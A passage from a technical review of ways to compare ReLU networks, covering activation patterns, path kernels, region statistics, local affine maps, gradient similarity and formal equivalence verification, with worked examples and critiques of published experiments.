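With one hidden layer, the Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of boundaries a path between them must cross. Park and colleagues interpret it this way for deep networks too, but there it is only a lower bound, because it does not count the repeated crossings that Gaines and Bi point out.

A small network shows how misleading the count can be. Give its first layer the pre-activations x and x + 10, and its second layer a single neuron with the pre-activation

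2ρ(x) − ρ(x + 10) + 9.

For every x above −10, this equals |x| − 1. The patterns, with the second-layer neuron's digit last, are:

| Input | Pattern | Distance from the pattern at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 011 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 010 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 110 | 2 |
| 2 | 111 | 1 |

As the input moves from −2 to 2, the second-layer neuron switches off at −1 and on again at 1. These two changes cancel, so the patterns at −2 and 2 differ in only one digit, although the path crosses three boundaries. In Hamming distance, 2 is therefore closer to −2 than 0.5 is, even though 0.5 lies between them. *The Space Between* (2025) illustrates this effect, and *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) also compares straight walks through the input space with the corresponding paths through the patterns. Both papers treat this effect as a sign that the network folds its input space.

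*ReLU Code Space* (2020) proposes using the Hamming distance between two regions' patterns to check whether the regions are adjacent. With one hidden layer, two regions whose patterns differ in one digit always touch. This is not true in the example above, where the patterns for the regions containing −2 and 2 differ in one digit, but two other regions lie between them.

We can still compare two networks' tables. If both networks fold the input space in the same way, their distances will shrink for the same pairs of inputs. But a small distance in a deep network does not mean that two inputs are close together, or even that few boundaries separate them.

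### Counting shared active paths

A related measure counts whole paths through the network. A path runs from an input coordinate to the output through one neuron in each hidden layer, and it is active if all its neurons are. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, define the similarity of two inputs x and x′ as

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (number of paths active at both, from any one input coordinate).

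The second factor is easy to compute because it is a product over the layers. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, with the patterns 110 110 at one input and 011 110 at another. One first-layer neuron and two second-layer neurons are active at both inputs, so the inputs share 1 × 2 = 2 of the nine paths. If the second input's first-layer pattern were 001, no first-layer neuron would be active at both inputs, and they would share no paths even though their second-layer patterns are identical.

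Like the Hamming distance, this kernel gives one number for each pair of inputs and needs no pairing of neurons. But it ignores neurons that are off at both inputs, so it distinguishes the two sides of a boundary and would no longer treat p and q as identical. The path counts are better than the full kernel for comparing networks, because the factor x · x′ is the same in both networks and would tend to make any two tables look alike.

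The kernel K comes from the theory of training, where the neural tangent kernel describes how a small training step on one input changes the output at another. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that if each neuron's on/off states stay fixed and the weights are random and independent of them, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network is proportional to K. For networks with one hidden layer, *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (2025) shows how the number of neurons active at both inputs enters the tangent kernel. Chaudhari and Moura prove that the tangent kernel is exactly a constant times this number for one-layer networks of any width, if only the hidden biases change during training and every output weight has the same size. A training step then changes the output equally at any two inputs with the same pattern, however far apart they are.

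Lakshminarayanan and Singh did not compare the kernels of two networks. They tested how much of a network's performance depends on its on/off states, by taking the states from one network and applying them to a second network with its own weights. The first network stayed fixed, and the second learned its weights from scratch. Test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for two convolutional architectures were:

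| Source of the on/off states | With global average pooling, Adam optimiser | Without pooling, plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 67.1% | 58.9% |
| Trained network | 79.7% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary ReLU training | 80.3% | 67.0% |

They conclude from results like those in the first column that the states store almost all the useful information. The second column supports this less well, since the trained states closed only about half of the gap. Random states also achieved most of the performance in both cases. The experiment suggests that patterns are worth comparing, but they have limits, because the second network still had to learn its weights from the labels.

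In *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Lorik, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024) come closer to comparing networks. They trained a ReLU network with five layers of 16 neurons on points around a circle, where the target varied slowly on one half and quickly on the other. They trained a second network on the same task, but took its on/off states from a separate purely linear network, so that each neuron was active on a half-space. For both networks, they plotted the table of shared path counts before training, after three epochs and after 200. In both, the slowly varying half developed many more active paths than the other half, and this was already visible after three epochs.

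Lorik and colleagues cite this resemblance as one reason to treat the second network as a stand-in for the first. They judged the resemblance by eye, although they could have scored it by correlating the two tables. Rácz and Daróczy (2021), in *Gradient representations in ReLU networks as similarity functions*, measure similarity using gradients with respect to the weights, but again only between the inputs of one network.

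### Comparing the number, size and shape of regions

Researchers compare different networks by summary statistics of their regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) trained the same encoder with seven methods. Three use class labels. The other four are self-supervised, meaning they learn from unlabelled images, mainly by giving two altered copies of an image similar representations. SimCLR and MoCo also push the representations of different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not.

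For each network, Muthivhi and van Zyl computed the regions in a plane through three images from different classes. They report results for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images:

| Method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (labels) | 12,817 | 0.88 | 78,178 | 0.80 |
| Triplet loss (labels) | 7,365 | 0.85 | 41,413 | 0.82 |
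| SupCon (labels) | 11,349 | 0.86 | 40,988 | 0.81 |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 0.84 | 8,080 | 0.76 |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 0.66 | 35,996 | 0.71 |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 0.79 | 10,731 | 0.75 |
| BYOL | 3,730 | 0.68 | 20,946 | 0.76 |

Apart from MoCo, the self-supervised networks had far fewer regions than the supervised ones. But the number of regions is a poor measure of how similar two networks are. On MNIST, SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions, with nearly equal mean areas (0.399 and 0.392), yet their accuracies differed by 11 percentage points. On FashionMNIST, BYOL had almost twice as many regions as SimSiam, but their accuracies were about the same.

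Muthivhi and van Zyl also report the regions' mean area, number of edges and eccentricity (how elongated they are), but these measures add limited information. The mean area is the total area divided by the number of regions, and the total varied little between the methods, so the mean mostly reflects the number of regions. The mean number of edges was between 3.52 and 3.57 for every network on both datasets. It had little room to vary because Gaines and Bi's theorem limits the average number of neighbours in a plane to four. Eccentricity is calculated from a box aligned with the plane's axes, so rotating the axes would change the score. For example, a thin diagonal region fits into a square box and so counts as perfectly round.

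Even a complete list of the regions' sizes does not determine where they are. On [−1, 2], the network ρ(x) + ρ(x − 0.5) has regions of length 1, 0.5 and 1.5, from left to right, and ρ(x − 0.5) + ρ(x − 1) has regions of length 1.5, 0.5 and 1. Every summary of the number and size of the regions is the same for both networks, but the Rand index is 0.78 and the variation of information is 0.64 nats, so these partitions are further apart than those of R and S.

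If two partitions have different summaries, the partitions differ, so summaries are useful for following one network through training. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that SimSiam needs to avoid collapse, a failure in which all images get nearly the same representation. After about 150 training steps, the number of regions had fallen to about 5 per cent of its initial value. The spread of the representations, a standard warning sign, did not begin to fall steadily until around step 400.

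## Comparing the affine maps attached to the regions

None of the measures so far distinguishes the ramp R from the negative ramp −R. Their affine maps differ on the middle region, where R applies x and −R applies −x, because the slope depends on the output weights as well as on the hidden neurons. Comparing the maps also shows that I₀ and I₀.₅ compute the same function, since both apply the map x on every region even though their boundaries differ.

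### The map at a single input

Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning software uses for training, computes the slope M of the map at an input x without needing the partition. The offset is then v = f(x) − Mx. At x = 0.5, for example, R and the shifted ramp S both have slope 1, so their maps differ only in the offset. R outputs 0.5, so its offset is 0. S outputs 0.4, so its offset is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

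If two networks have the same slope and offset at an input that lies inside a region of each, they compute the same function wherever those two regions overlap. Equal outputs at the input don't guarantee this, since R and the constant 0.5 have the same output at x = 0.5 but nowhere else. The overlap can be tiny. Hanin and Rolnick measured an average distance of less than 0.01 from an input to the nearest boundary in an MNIST network of 192 neurons.

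Automatic differentiation can give the wrong slope on a boundary. Most software sets the slope of ρ at zero to 0. Both neurons of I_c have a pre-activation of zero at x = −c, so the software returns a slope of 0 there, although the function's slope is 1. Real inputs rarely fall exactly on a boundary.

A more common problem is that two classifiers can have different maps but make the same predictions. A network that sorts digits has ten outputs, each with its own map, and it predicts the digit with the highest output. Adding the same function to all ten outputs changes every map without changing any prediction. One remedy is to subtract the average of the ten maps from each before comparing networks.

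The slope and offset depend only on the function the network computes, so comparing them measures functional similarity in Klabunde and colleagues' sense. The comparison works for networks of any depth and width. Because it is made at one input at a time, it works even though nearly every image has a region to itself.

### Clustering the maps of MNIST networks

Sattelberg and colleagues compared local maps in their 2020 preprint, using four networks that they had trained on MNIST. The journal version, Sattelberg and colleagues (2023), adds a fifth network and keeps all the figures for the other four. The networks are:

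- a dense (fully connected) network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons
- two small convolutional networks, Conv1 and Conv2, with the same architecture but different initial weights
- Inception-v3 and ResNet-152, two large image classifiers from the mid-2010s

The last two contain other kinds of layer as well, but to the researchers' knowledge they are still affine on each region.

For MNIST, each output's local map consists of 784 slopes, one per pixel, and one offset. Sattelberg and colleagues first tested how many different maps a network needs. For each output, they collected the local maps at all 60,000 training images and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k clusters and represents each cluster by its average. Then, for each test image and each of the ten outputs, they computed the network's local map, replaced it with the nearest cluster average and applied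 that average to the image. They chose the digit with the highest result. The table gives the number of correct labels out of 10,000.

| Clusters per output | Dense | Conv1 | Conv2 | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 9,603 | 9,807 | 9,804 | 9,908 | 9,892 |
| 1 | 8,679 | 6,766 | 6,366 | 974 | 1,432 |
| 10 | 9,231 | 8,639 | 8,672 | 9,660 | 8,166 |
| 100 | 9,434 | 9,382 | 9,421 | 9,689 | 8,458 |
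| 1,000 | 9,508 | 9,586 | 9,603 | 9,695 | 8,982 |
| 10,000 | 9,554 | 9,696 | 9,673 | 9,752 | 9,381 |

With one cluster per output, every image gets the same ten maps, so the result is a linear classifier. The dense network's average maps label 8,679 images correctly. The preprint calls this very close to the accuracy of the best linear classifier, although one trained directly on MNIST usually labels about 92 per cent of images correctly.

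Inception's score of 974 does not establish Sattelberg and colleagues' conclusion that no linear map approximates the network. The MNIST test set contains exactly 974 eights, so the average maps probably label every image as an eight. That would show only that averaging local maps is a poor way to approximate Inception. A linear classifier that labels 92 per cent of the images correctly must agree with Inception, which labels 99 per cent correctly, on at least 91 per cent of them.

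With ten clusters per output, Inception reaches 9,660, more than the original dense network. Sattelberg and colleagues conclude that about ten regions can approximate its behaviour. But the full network still has to run on every test image to select the clusters, and ten clusters for each of ten outputs allow ten billion selections. If images of the same digit have similar local maps, the digit could be identified from the selection alone. One could check this by applying the selected averages to a fixed image, such as the mean of the training set, instead of the test image. If accuracy stayed high, it would come from the selection, not the maps.

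ResNet needs far more maps. Even with 10,000 clusters, averaging six training images each, it labels only 9,381 images correctly. According to the preprint, clustering is only a tool for analysis, because there is no known way to turn the clusters into a simpler network.

### Fitting one network's maps to another's

Unlike clustering, which describes one network at a time, the second experiment compares two. For one output, let C₁ be the table of the first network's local maps, with a row of 785 numbers for each training image. Let C₂ be the corresponding table for the second network. Least squares finds the 785 × 785 matrix T that makes C₁T as close as possible to C₂.

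Sattelberg and colleagues first tried this on two small networks for the exclusive-or problem, which has two inputs, so T is only 3 × 3. They sampled both networks on a 101 × 101 grid and plotted each local map as a point, with its slopes and offset as coordinates. One network's points looked almost like a rotation of the other's, and the fit worked well in both directions. However, the fitted function had jumps. T changes the offsets as well as the slopes, so neighbouring maps no longer have to meet at the boundary between their regions.

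For MNIST, they computed the first network's local maps at each test image, multiplied them by the fitted matrices and used the results to classify the image. The table gives the number of correct labels out of 10,000, with the networks' original scores on the diagonal.

| From | To dense | To Conv1 | To Conv2 | To Inception | To ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 9,603 | 9,536 | 9,519 | 9,290 | 9,068 |
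| Conv1 | 9,567 | 9,807 | 9,776 | 9,662 | 9,588 |
| Conv2 | 9,562 | 9,786 | 9,804 | 9,644 | 9,579 |
| Inception | 8,868 | 9,488 | 9,511 | 9,908 | 9,536 |
| ResNet | 9,320 | 9,738 | 9,739 | 9,838 | 9,892 |

Conv1 and Conv2 map onto each other with almost no loss. For some other pairs, the result depends on the direction of the mapping. Mapping Inception to the dense network gives 8,868, while the reverse gives 9,290. Mapping ResNet to Inception gives 9,838, while the reverse gives 9,536.

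The two small convolutional networks show roughly how much the scores depend on the initial weights. Swapping one for the other as the source or the target never changes a score by more than 23 images. The asymmetries are much larger, but Sattelberg and colleagues trained only one Inception and one ResNet, so other copies of these architectures might behave differently.

Sattelberg and colleagues take the asymmetry between the two large networks as a sign that ResNet picks up information that may not generalise. A simpler possible explanation is that one network's maps vary more than the other's, whether or not the extra variation is useful. For example, the zero matrix turns any network's maps into those of a network that always outputs 0, but no matrix can turn that network's maps into those of a network whose output varies.

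### Do the networks solve the task in the same way?

Sattelberg and colleagues conclude that many of these networks are "solving problems in qualitatively similar ways", but give several reasons for caution. All the networks learned the same task with the same loss function, so they would be expected to approximate the same function. Small differences in accuracy may hide important differences in what the networks do. MNIST is also simple and nearly linear, and the networks were trained in similar ways.

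A more serious problem is that the scores count correct labels and do not measure how closely the fitted maps match the target's. If T were the identity matrix, the fitted network would be the source network and would get its original score. For Inception this is 9,908, the highest entry in its row. Leaving the maps unchanged would therefore give the highest score in every comparison in the table, but we would learn nothing about the second network.

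A lower baseline is a fit that ignores the source and always returns the target's average map. It would get the one-cluster scores from the first table. When the dense network is the target, the baseline scores 8,679, and the fit from Inception's maps improves on it by only 189 images. When Inception or ResNet is the target, the baseline scores close to chance while the fitted maps score above 9,000, so the source's maps must carry some information about the target's.

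That information may be only which digit the image shows. He et al. found that activation patterns reflect an image's class, and the pattern determines the local map, so images of the same digit probably have similar maps. A 785 × 785 matrix can send any ten linearly independent maps to any ten others, so it can turn the source's average map for each digit into the target's, even if the networks share only their labels.

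The ten fitted matrices are also very large. Each has 616,225 entries, so together they have about 60 times as many free numbers as the dense network has parameters. With 60,000 training images, least squares cannot simply memorise the target's maps, so overfitting is probably not the main problem. But a fitted matrix has enough freedom to undo differences that matter. For example, the local maps distinguish R from −R, but minus the identity matrix maps one perfectly onto the other, so the fit makes the two networks look the same again.

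Research on stitching, which Godfrey and colleagues used to compare networks, supports this concern. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could join small ResNets with high accuracy even when the two layers came from very different depths, provided the sending layer was the deeper one. They suspect that the fitted map finds something other than what the receiving layer expects, but which gives similar results. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched models for different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into MNIST networks. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to the standard method's failure to check which changes to the input each model ignores. These studies fitted activations rather than local maps, but they too judged the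 fit by whether the stitched network could still do the task.

Three controls would help settle what the MNIST table shows. The first uses an untrained network as the source. If its maps fit a trained network's almost as well, the high scores don't depend on anything the source learned. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) included such a control when comparing networks with human brain scans, and an untrained network matched the early visual areas better than any trained one. In area V1, it scored 0.031 higher than the network with standard training, and the standard deviation across random seeds was at most 0.006.

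The second control is to train a source network on the same images with randomly scrambled labels. Such a network has to memorise its labels, so there is no reason to expect it to solve the task the way the target does. If its maps fit just as well, the fit does not show a shared solution.

The third is to compare errors. Inception mislabels 92 test images, and the fit from ResNet to Inception mislabels 162. If the fit reproduces Inception, it should repeat more of Inception's mistakes than ResNet does on its own. Some overlap is normal even without fitting. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Jiang and others that two separately trained copies of a network disagree about as often as each one is wrong. If each copy is wrong on 2 per cent of images and they disagree on 2 per cent, they share about half their errors, assuming they make the same mistake whenever both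 are wrong.

Sattelberg and colleagues report none of these controls. A general literature search found no replication with more networks or harder images. The search was not aimed at finding one, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Comparing gradients directly

The fitted matrix is unnecessary when two networks have the same inputs and outputs, because their gradients at an image are already lists of the same pixels. A simple measure is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients,

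cos θ = (∇f(x) · ∇g(x)) / (|∇f(x)| |∇g(x)|),

averaged over a sample of inputs. It is 1 if both outputs rise fastest in the same direction, 0 if the directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

*DRIFT* (2025) squares this cosine, using gradients of the training loss, and calls the result "gradient consensus". The paper uses it to predict whether an attack on one version of a classifier will also fool another. Squaring is unsuitable for comparing functions because it removes the sign. For inputs between 0 and 1, the slopes of R and −R have a cosine of −1, which squaring turns into 1, the value for perfect agreement.

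The cosine also ignores the lengths of the gradients and is undefined where either gradient is zero. The mean squared difference between the slopes avoids both problems:

| Networks compared on [−1, 2] | Mean squared slope difference | Largest gap between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| R and −R | 1.33 | 2 |
| R and S | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| R and the two-layer ramp | 0 | 0 |
| I₀ and I₀.₅ | 0 | 0 |

For R and −R, the slopes differ by 2 on a third of the interval, which gives 4/3. For R and S, they differ by 1 on two stretches of length 0.1. Unlike LayerDistance, this measure ranks the pairs in the same order as the gaps between their outputs. It cannot detect a constant difference, because R and R + 5 have the same slopes everywhere, so the outputs must be compared as well.

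A large difference between slopes also doesn't imply a large difference between outputs. If we add to R a fine zigzag of height 0.001 whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, the slope changes by 1 everywhere except at the corners, but the output changes by at most 0.001. With many inputs, the gradients can also differ in directions in which the data never vary. Some pixels at the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image. If black is stored as zero, training on these images doesn't change the weights from such a pixel to a dense network's first layer, so the weights keep their random initial values unless weight decay shrinks them. Two networks with different seeds will then have unrelated slopes for that pixel, even if their outputs agree on every image.

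Raw gradients can agree very little between separately trained networks. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, all trained to estimate motion from films and with the same wiring, taken from maps of the fly's brain. The gradients of two models with respect to the same input had a mean cosine of 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. For pairs of convolutional networks of the same size but with different seeds, the mean was −0.08, though this comes from only six networks.

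A cosine of 0.14 is small but may still be more than chance. Two random directions in 784 dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.036. But real gradients often vary smoothly between neighbouring inputs, which reduces the effective number of dimensions and makes larger cosines more likely by chance. The best baseline would be the cosine between two networks' gradients at unrelated inputs.

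Dhawan also tested whether models with more similar gradients share more weaknesses, by taking small changes to a film that reversed one model's estimate of the direction of motion and checking whether they did the same to another model. When each change was scaled to the smallest size that worked on the first model, 15 per cent carried over between fly models and 29 per cent between convolutional networks of the same size. With changes of a fixed size, 61 per cent carried over between fly models and 50 per cent between convolutional networks. The fly models' higher gradient cosine therefore did not consistently correspond to more changes carrying over.

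*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) found even less agreement in a study of heat stress in corals. It used gradients to select the most important features and repeated the selection with different random seeds. The selected sets overlapped no more than random ones, with a stability index between 0.00 and 0.06, where 1 means identical sets. With the same seed but different training samples, the index rose to between 0.13 and 0.30, so the initial weights affected the selection more than the data did. This is an extreme case, because thirteen samples constrain a network's gradient in very few directions.

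Coarser measures agree much better across networks than raw gradients do. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks of Image Authenticity* (2026), ten copies of each image network produced similar heatmaps of the image areas that mattered for their judgements. For LIME, a method that hides patches of an image and records how the output changes, the mean correlation was about 0.85. Hiding whole patches averages out pixel-level differences, which may explain much of the contrast with raw gradients. Some of the correlation could also come from the networks tending to focus on the same part of every picture.

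None of these studies gives the cosine for ordinary ReLU classifiers on a standard image set. Sattelberg and colleagues computed the gradients of their five MNIST networks but compared them by eye, from pictures of them at a single image of a four. Only Conv1 and Conv2 looked alike to them. Yet the fitted maps scored over 9,000 for every pair except Inception to dense, which is another reason to doubt that a high score means two networks have similar local maps.

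## Computing the gap between outputs region by region

Once we know the affine map that each network applies on each region, we can calculate exactly how far apart the outputs are. Intersecting every region of one network with every region of the other gives the common refinement, and each of its pieces lies inside a single region of both networks. If the first network computes Mx + v on a piece and the second computes M′x + v′, their difference there is

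(M − M′)x + (v − v′),

which is again affine. On a bounded piece, an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at corners, so the largest gap is at a corner too. The average gap on a piece is the gap at its centre of mass, provided the difference has the same sign throughout. If the sign changes, we first cut the piece where the difference is zero.

For the ramp R and the shifted ramp S on [−1, 2], the refinement has five pieces:

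| Piece | R − S | Largest gap | Area under the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.1 | x | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 to 1.1 | 1.1 − x | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest gap is 0.1, and the areas also add up to 0.1. Dividing this total area by the length of the interval gives an average gap of 0.033. For R and −R, the difference is 2R, which rises from 0 to 2 between 0 and 1 and then stays at 2. For I₀ and I₀.₅, the refinement has cuts at −0.5 and 0, but the difference is zero on every piece.

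| Networks compared on [−1, 2] | Largest gap | Integrated gap | LayerDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and −R | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| R and S | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| I₀ and I₀.₅ | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The gaps depend only on the two functions, so hidden symmetries cannot affect them. The partition only organises the calculation.

With more inputs, a piece can have too many corners to list. A cube in 784 dimensions, for example, has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. A linear program finds the largest difference on a piece without listing its corners, but the exact average requires computing volumes, which is infeasible in high dimensions. The number of pieces also grows. A network with four inputs and one layer of 16 neurons has up to 2,517 regions, and the common refinement of two such networks has up to 41,449, the maximum for 32 hyperplanes.

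The set of inputs has to be bounded. R and the single neuron ρ(x) differ by x − 1 when x > 1, so their largest gap is 1 on [−1, 2], but the gap grows without limit on the whole line.

### Agreement within a tolerance and agreement on the label

Often it is enough to know that the gap is small. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) uses two definitions of agreement over a chosen set of inputs. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε at every input in the set. They are top-1 equivalent if they predict the same label, the one with the highest output, at every input in the set.

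R and S are equivalent within a tolerance of 0.11 but not of 0.09. We can turn them into classifiers by giving each a second output that is always 0.5. The predicted label then changes at x = 0.5 for R and at x = 0.6 for S, so the labels disagree between these points even though the outputs are never more than 0.1 apart. Conversely, multiplying all of a classifier's outputs by 100 preserves every label but can create a large gap between the original and scaled outputs.

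The margin, the highest output's lead over the second highest, links the two definitions. If no output differs by more than τ between the two networks, the highest can fall by at most τ and any other can rise by at most τ, so a label with a margin above 2τ cannot change. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule to transfer robustness proofs from a pruned network (one with some weights or neurons removed) to the original.

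### Following sets of inputs through both networks

NNEquiv, a program from the 2021 paper, can compute the common refinement one piece at a time. It stores a set of inputs as a list of linear inequalities, together with the affine map that the network has applied to the set so far. At each ReLU, the program checks whether the neuron's pre-activation can be positive for some inputs in the set and negative for others. If so, it splits the set in two and adds the matching inequality to each part.

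When a set reaches the first network's output, the program takes the original inputs that satisfy the accumulated inequalities and runs them through the second network, which may split them further. Both networks are affine on each final set, so a linear program finds the largest difference between their outputs there.

R splits [−1, 2] at 0 and 1. S then splits the middle piece at 0.1 and the last piece at 1.1, but leaves the piece from −1 to 0 whole. This produces the five pieces in the table above.

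Splitting at every ReLU took 54,390 seconds in total on nine test cases. To save time, NNEquiv can enclose the ReLU's bent graph in a parallelogram, which makes the set of possible outputs slightly too large. If the gap stays below ε even on this larger set, NNEquiv doesn't have to split; otherwise it splits and checks again. The fastest practical version took 1,553 seconds, and a version given the right stopping points for splitting in advance would have taken 635.

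The test cases were small. Some used ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The others used MNIST digits reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. The second network in each pair was either a retrained copy or a "student" trained to imitate the first. Teuber and colleagues compared NNEquiv with MILPEquiv, a 2020 tool that encodes both networks in one optimisation problem, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU's state. The time limit was three hours.

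| Pairs | Property | NNEquiv (seconds) | MILPEquiv (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, two retrained copies | ε = 0.05 | 167 and 327 | Neither finished |
| ACAS Xu, two students | ε = 0.05 | 85 and 109 | One unfinished, one 320 |
| MNIST, one pair | ε = 15 | 36 | 20 |
| MNIST, four pairs | Same top label | 13 to 707 | 4 to 386 |

NNEquiv was faster than MILPEquiv on all the ACAS Xu pairs but on only one of the five MNIST pairs. In a test on 900 sets of inputs that each contained a known disagreement, NNEquiv found a disagreement within two minutes in 890 of the sets, while MILPEquiv did so in 305.

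These proofs cover limited sets of inputs. The researchers trained the networks so that they were likely to agree on parts of the input space, then chose sets that were hard for the version that splits at every ReLU.

### The difficulty of proving agreement

The same paper proves that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. The proof starts from the known NP-complete problem of finding an input for which a network N satisfies a list of linear constraints on its input and output. It constructs a second network whose output is N(x) plus a term that reaches ε exactly when x satisfies all the constraints. Finding an input where the two networks differ by at least ε therefore solves the original problem.

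Sälzer and Lange (2021) explain in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* why such problems are in NP. Once we guess whether each ReLU is on or off, we only have to solve a linear program. Guessing this for both networks in a comparison amounts to choosing one piece of their common refinement.

If two networks disagree, a single input can prove it, and anyone can check that input by running both networks on it. Nobody knows how to give an equally short proof of agreement for every pair that agrees. Unless P = NP, no algorithm is fast on all pairs, though some may be fast on many pairs that arise in practice.

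Allowing a tolerance can make the problem harder. If both networks have one hidden layer, the fast equality test of Stargalla and colleagues only has to check that all the kinks in the difference between their outputs cancel. With a tolerance, the kinks no longer have to cancel, so a test has to find the largest difference.

Finding the largest gap between two networks' outputs is NP-hard even if the second network always outputs zero. Suppose each node i of a graph has a coordinate xᵢ between −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer can add up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the edges. This sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is −1 or 1 and each edge between a −1 and a 1 contributes 2. Finding the largest output therefore means dividing the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them, which is the NP-hard maximum cut problem.

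With a second hidden layer, testing for exact equality becomes hard for a similar reason. Applying one more ReLU to a network's output gives zero everywhere exactly when that output is never positive. Questions like whether an output is ever positive are known to be hard, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues use this to show that their fast equality test cannot extend to all networks whose first layer is wider than the input, unless P = NP. They expect the problem to remain hard for generic networks of this kind, but have not proved it.

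### Bounding the difference directly

A program that bounds the outputs of two networks separately cannot use their similarity, even though nearly identical networks should be easier to compare. On [−1, 2], ρ(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ρ(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts R between −1 and 2 and S between −0.9 and 1.9. From these ranges alone, the gap could be as large as 2.9.

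Differential verification, which the tool ReluDiff introduced in 2020, instead tracks the difference between corresponding neurons. If h and h′ are the two networks' activations at one layer, the pre-activations at the next differ by

W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′ + (b − b′).

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the other two add the effect of different weights and biases. In R and S, the pre-activations of corresponding neurons differ by 0.1, so their activations differ by between 0 and 0.1. The output subtracts the second neuron from the first, so the gap is at most 0.1, a bound that requires no splitting. For two copies of the same network, every term is zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example where the method proves a difference of exactly 0.

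This works only if corresponding neurons are in the same position in both networks. If we list the neurons of S in the opposite order, the same calculation gives a bound of 3.8, which is worse than bounding the networks separately. Pairing the neurons first, as LayerDistance does, would restore the bound of 0.1. In the 2021 study, ReluDiff was fast on ACAS Xu copies with truncated weights, which differed from the originals by about 0.00009 on average. On retrained copies, which differed by about 0.48 on average, it was slower than NNEquiv at tolerances of 5 or less and timed out at the tightest ones.

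Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, improved the method in a tool called VeryDiff. It represents both the networks' values and their difference as zonotopes, which are sums of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. Sharing the variables preserves information about how different neurons depend on the same input. If the resulting bound is too loose, VeryDiff halves the set of inputs along one coordinate and tries again, so it never has to list the regions. The second network in each test was a pruned version of the first, sometimes with further training. The table gives the number of cases in which each tool proved ε-equivalence or found a counterexample:

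| Tool | ACAS Xu proofs | ACAS Xu counterexamples | MNIST proofs | MNIST counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not reported | not reported |

α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers for single networks, which can compare two networks if someone combines them into one. VeryDiff proved the most equivalences, but α,β-CROWN and NNEquiv found more counterexamples on MNIST. VeryDiff does not guarantee an answer in every case, and its advantage may shrink as the weights move further apart. The MNIST proofs cover small changes to particular images, either to all pixels or to a few chosen ones.

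Tracking the difference did not help with top-1 equivalence, which the same paper proves is also coNP-complete. Suppose label A has the highest output in the first network by a tiny margin, and the bound allows that margin to be 0.1 lower in the second network. Another label might then have the highest output in the second network. Teuber, Kern and colleagues therefore require the labels to match only where the first network's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here means the label's value after softmax, a function that converts the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. A confidence of δ implies a margin of at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), or about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. By the 2τ rule, an output gap below 1.09 cannot change the label at that confidence.

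They tested this definition on networks that classify particle jets at CERN, using larger boxes of inputs instead of small neighbourhoods around data points. VeryDiff proved 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. Some proofs needed a confidence of 0.9999999, which they call "an extremely limited guarantee". The definition also allows the second network to disagree wherever the first is unsure, so it relies on the first network's confidence being trustworthy.

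### Work since 2025

Some recent work tries to reuse proofs. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes combinations of neuron states that the original network's proof ruled out and checks whether they are still impossible in a compressed version. This often succeeded after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits, but worked less well after pruning, which changed more of the neurons' states. In this case, similar activation patterns reduce the computation needed to prove similar behaviour, but they do not replace the proof. As *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) points out, a proof about one compressed network does not cover the others that the same compression method could produce.

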